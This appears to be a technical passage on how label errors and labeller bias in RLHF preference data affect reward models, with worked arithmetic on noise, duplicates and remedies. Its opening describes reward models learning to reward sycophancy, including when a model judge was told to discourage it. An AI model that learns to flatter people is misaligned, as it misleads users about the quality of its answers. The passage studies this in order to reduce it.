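Suppose labellers treat flattery as worth an extra 0.5 in reward. When two replies are otherwise equally good, they choose the flattering one about 62% of the time. With 100 such comparisons, the measured share will usually be within about five points of 62%, and with 10,000, within half a point. Extra labels therefore bring the reward model's bonus for flattery closer to 0.5 instead of removing it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how labellers who favour agreement lead to a reward model that does the same.

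Model judges can pass on such errors too. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma chose between responses using a written constitution that discouraged sycophancy, but a reward model trained on its choices gave sycophancy a positive weight. The paper suggests preventing this by requiring weights of at least zero for desirable traits and at most zero for undesirable ones. This only works for traits the developers have thought to measure.

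Position bias often does less harm to training data, because a reward model normally scores a response without knowing whether it was shown first or second. If the order is random, a preference for the first position acts like noise. But if one model's responses always come first, the reward model will learn to favour that model's style.

Working conditions might also bias many labellers in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress could change which responses people prefer. They propose ways to test this but report no experiment. Hidden duplicates would miss such a change if labellers were under the same stress both times they rated the item.

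### What happens when researchers add errors on purpose?

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly reversed up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 160,000 human comparisons, and then trained reward models on the data. Reversing 10% of the labels reduced the accuracy of DeBERTa, the smaller of two models, by only 0.9 percentage points. Its accuracy stayed above 61% even with 30% reversed.

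The average reward gap fell much faster. For DeBERTa, it halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and for a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, it halved at 32.6%. The faster fall fits the arithmetic above, in which random flips shrink the gaps but leave the better response ahead. For a 95% preference, the formula predicts that the gap will halve at about 15% flips. But it can't explain the Gemma result, because even the weakest preferences should lose half their gap by 25%. Wu suggests that larger models are more robust.

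Accuracy also looked stable partly because the test labels came from the same dataset and contained errors too. In a separate experiment, Wu found that people agreed with existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time.

The effect of wrong labels also depended on which pairs had them. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on pairs with the smallest reward gaps, DeBERTa's ranking changed on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps changed 23%, and reversing a random 30% changed about 20%. Wu concludes that errors on close calls are especially harmful. But the experiment reversed every label on the close pairs, which trained the model on the opposite of what people preferred. A labeller who finds those pairs hard would still get about half of them right, so ordinary inconsistency should do less harm.

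Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the original labels scored the chosen responses. As the share of reversed labels rose, choosing this way helped less, and at 50% it didn't help at all. Yet even the model trained with half the labels reversed gave its chosen responses higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the responses were steadily improving.

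Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested a reward model on RewardBench, a separate benchmark whose labels they left unchanged. Their training labels had seven levels, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, with a tie in the middle. They replaced some labels with a random level. A random level reverses a preference only three times in seven, so the share of reversed labels is lower than the share replaced:

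| Labels replaced at random | Preferences reversed, approximately | Average RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% |

Reversing about a fifth of the preferences therefore led to an 8.6-point drop, although some of that drop may come from replacements that became ties or had the wrong strength. With half the labels replaced, accuracy fell much more on reasoning (from 80.4% to 61.9%) than on safety (from 89.7% to 87.8%).

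Moving labels up or down by one level did much less harm. Even when Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label, accuracy was 84.6%, about the same as with no noise. They call this a systematic shift, but each label was equally likely to move in either direction, so the changes mostly cancelled out. The result doesn't show that reward models stay accurate when all labellers err in the same direction.

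More data can make up for some random noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used labels from a Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of 300,000 differed from a noiseless labeller's choice. Results followed the same scaling trend as with noiseless labels, though slightly less closely. The researchers suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the trend becomes clear.

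In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how label errors in reward model training data affect the language model trained with that reward model. They added errors to yes-or-no labels on single responses, with some responses more likely to get a wrong label than others. They then trained reward models with and without a correction for the errors, and used each one to train Qwen3-8B. The correction raised the language model's safety score on HarmBench from 0.665 to 0.794. On two other safety tests, the score rose from 0.287 to 0.515 and from 0.595 to 0.750. The comparison didn't include a language model trained with error-free labels, so it doesn't show how much damage remained after the correction.

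Errors may do more harm when training doesn't use a reward model to pool similar examples. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines training in which a program checks each answer against a stored solution. Accuracy fell measurably when 20% to 30% of the solutions were wrong. A wrong solution gives the same misleading feedback every time the question appears, so repetition doesn't average out the error.

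### Does removing inconsistent labellers help?

Ghafouri and colleagues examined what would happen if a team kept only its more consistent labellers. They measured consistency in PluriHarms by how much a labeller's scores varied within each type of harm. The less consistent half of the labellers gave harm scores that were 13.19 points out of 100 lower on average. Across all labellers, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

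Removing the less consistent labellers flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A team that removed them to reduce noise would therefore also make its data stricter.

The detailed results suggest a smaller effect. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five labellers for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be about 11%. The 18.6% figure seems to combine both sets of flips, since all 28 would be about 19%. Removing half the labellers at random would also flip some verdicts, but the study doesn't report how many.

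The researchers divided each person's variation within a type of harm by the variation in random selections of the same person's scores. If someone uses only half the scale, both numbers shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays the same. The ratio therefore adjusts for the fact that people who give high scores have less room to vary, which could otherwise explain the correlation.

The upper limit of the scale can still affect the ratio. Suppose a lenient labeller gives three prompts about weapons scores of 60, 75 and 90, and three about rudeness scores of 15, 30 and 45. A stricter labeller would add 30 points to each score but can't go above 100, so the weapons scores become 90, 100 and 100. The average ratio falls from 0.29 to 0.25, and the stricter labeller looks slightly more consistent only because the scale stops at 100. The lower limit can have the same effect on very lenient labellers.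 Bunching near 100 could therefore explain part of the correlation, but probably not all of it. Recalculating the correlation without prompts that many people scored near 0 or 100 would help test this.

Another, possibly more important, explanation is that prompts about the same type of harm don't all deserve the same score. A labeller who gives every question about drugs a high score will look consistent and strict, while one who gives a question about safe doses a low score and a request for a drug recipe a high one will look inconsistent and more lenient. Removing the second labeller would make the data worse. Exact duplicates avoid this problem, so a team should check whether labellers who score them inconsistently are also more lenient before concluding that inconsistency and leniency go together.

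### Choosing a remedy

Earlier work mostly tried to clean the labels or make training less sensitive to them. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the human labels in HH-RLHF with the preferences of eight reward models. On about 26% of pairs, at most three of the eight matched the human label. A language model trained on an automatically cleaned version of the dataset won or tied 77% of comparisons, judged by GPT-4, with one trained on the original. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) kept the labels unchanged and trained the language model to do reasonably well even under the least favourable of several reward scores.

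Using other models to clean the data removes careless errors, but it can also remove opinions that differ from those models' outputs. Noise estimates also depend on the method. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in HH-RLHF at 39%, compared with the 26% of labels that most of the reward models in the 2024 study rejected.

A manager who has planted repeats has several other options:

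| Remedy | Where it works best | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more labels on each pair and take the majority | Test sets, and pairs on which people slipped | Money, and the difference between a close call and a clear win |
| Use soft labels, such as 67% for A | Close calls | The strength of clear preferences on which someone slipped |
| Give inconsistent labellers less weight | Teams in which a few people guess | Some of those people's genuine opinions |
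| Drop weak preferences | Datasets with plenty of clear pairs | Information about small differences in quality |
| Remove inconsistent labellers | Obvious guessing | All of those people's labels, including the good ones |

Collecting more labels on the same pairs is often a poor use of a training budget. Suppose the budget covers 1,500 labels from people who mislabel 20% of pairs. They could label 1,500 pairs once, or label 500 pairs three times and take the majority, which cuts the error rate to about 10%. When a reward model is learning general patterns, a label with an error rate of e is worth roughly (1 − 2e)² of a perfect one. The 1,500 single labels are then worth about 540 perfect labels, and the 500 majority labels only about 310. Repeated labels make more sense for a test set, where taking the majority of three raises a perfect model's score from 80% to about 90%.

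A majority vote also exaggerates close calls. If people prefer A 80% of the time, a majority of three will favour A about 90% of the time, and the fitted reward gap will grow from 1.39 to 2.15. Soft labels avoid this by recording the split between votes. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes estimating them by averaging repeated labels, so two votes for A and one for B become a 67% preference for A. But if the vote for B was a mistake on a clear pair, 67% is far too low.

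Weighting labellers by self-agreement would give the highest weight to someone who always presses "A", unless the manager also swapped the order of the responses. The weights are imprecise when each labeller has only a few repeats.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped weak preferences because people repeated them less often, which left 291 of the 673 pairs on which someone had preferred one reply. A reward model trained only on clear wins may struggle to choose between two good responses, and it will often have to do so once the language model has improved. Afsharrad and colleagues kept the weak preferences and had the reward model learn how large a reward gap each level of preference represents. Their model made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for a model that ignored the strength of preferences.

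Another option is to correct the loss using a separate error rate for each item. Pan and colleagues found that this worked much better than using a single rate. On one dataset, HelpSteer, a reward model with no correction predicted the correct labels worse than guessing the average would have. With a single rate, it explained 10% of the variation in the labels, and with separate rates, 34%. But each item's error rate generally can't be worked out from noisy labels alone, so the method also needs some trusted labels. The researchers set aside 5% of their data for this. They suggest getting trusted labels from experts or repeated annotation, but repeats by the same labeller would not remove errors that person makes every time.

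For a typical batch, a reasonable plan is to remove graders who are clearly guessing, correct for the rate of slips on obvious pairs, and leave the close calls as they are. The manager should then compare the labels before and after these changes, and review the removed graders' work again if removing them made the labels stricter or changed which topics they cover.

### Removing the repeats before training

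The planted repeats can also distort the training data. In the invented batch of 500 pairs, leaving in the second copies would give 25 pairs twice as much influence as the others. This would hardly matter if the manager had picked those pairs at random, but it would matter if they were mostly hard pairs or came from one topic.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) studied the related problem of datasets with several nearly identical responses in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They proved that adding such copies can substantially change the rewards that standard training produces, even if nobody's preferences change. This happens because standard training ranks responses by their average win rate against all the others when people have different tastes.

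Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 75% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. A ranks first, with an average win rate of 67.5% to B's 65%. If a near-copy of C is added, results against C effectively count twice. This helps B more because B does especially well against C, so B moves into first place with an average of 73% to A's 70%.

Procaccia and colleagues prevent this by giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. Their result concerns extra responses, while a hidden duplicate adds another label for the same two responses. The same remedy still works, because if each of the two labels gets half the usual weight, the pair has as much total influence as a pair labeled once. If the labels conflict, this is equivalent to a soft label of 50%.

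A simpler option is to train on only the first label, or only the later one if labellers clearly improved during the job, and use the other to measure consistency. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded all 75 of its repeats from both training and evaluation. Damaged responses and artificial gold items should also be removed, unless the manager wants the reward model to learn from them.

The manager should remove the repeats before dividing the data into training and test sets. If 80% of the 525 labelled items go into training at random, about eight of the 25 repeated pairs will have one copy in each set. The reward model could then score well on those test items by memorising the training labels. Reworded and order-swapped copies cause the same problem, and a search for exact matches may miss them, so each copy should carry a hidden record of its original item.
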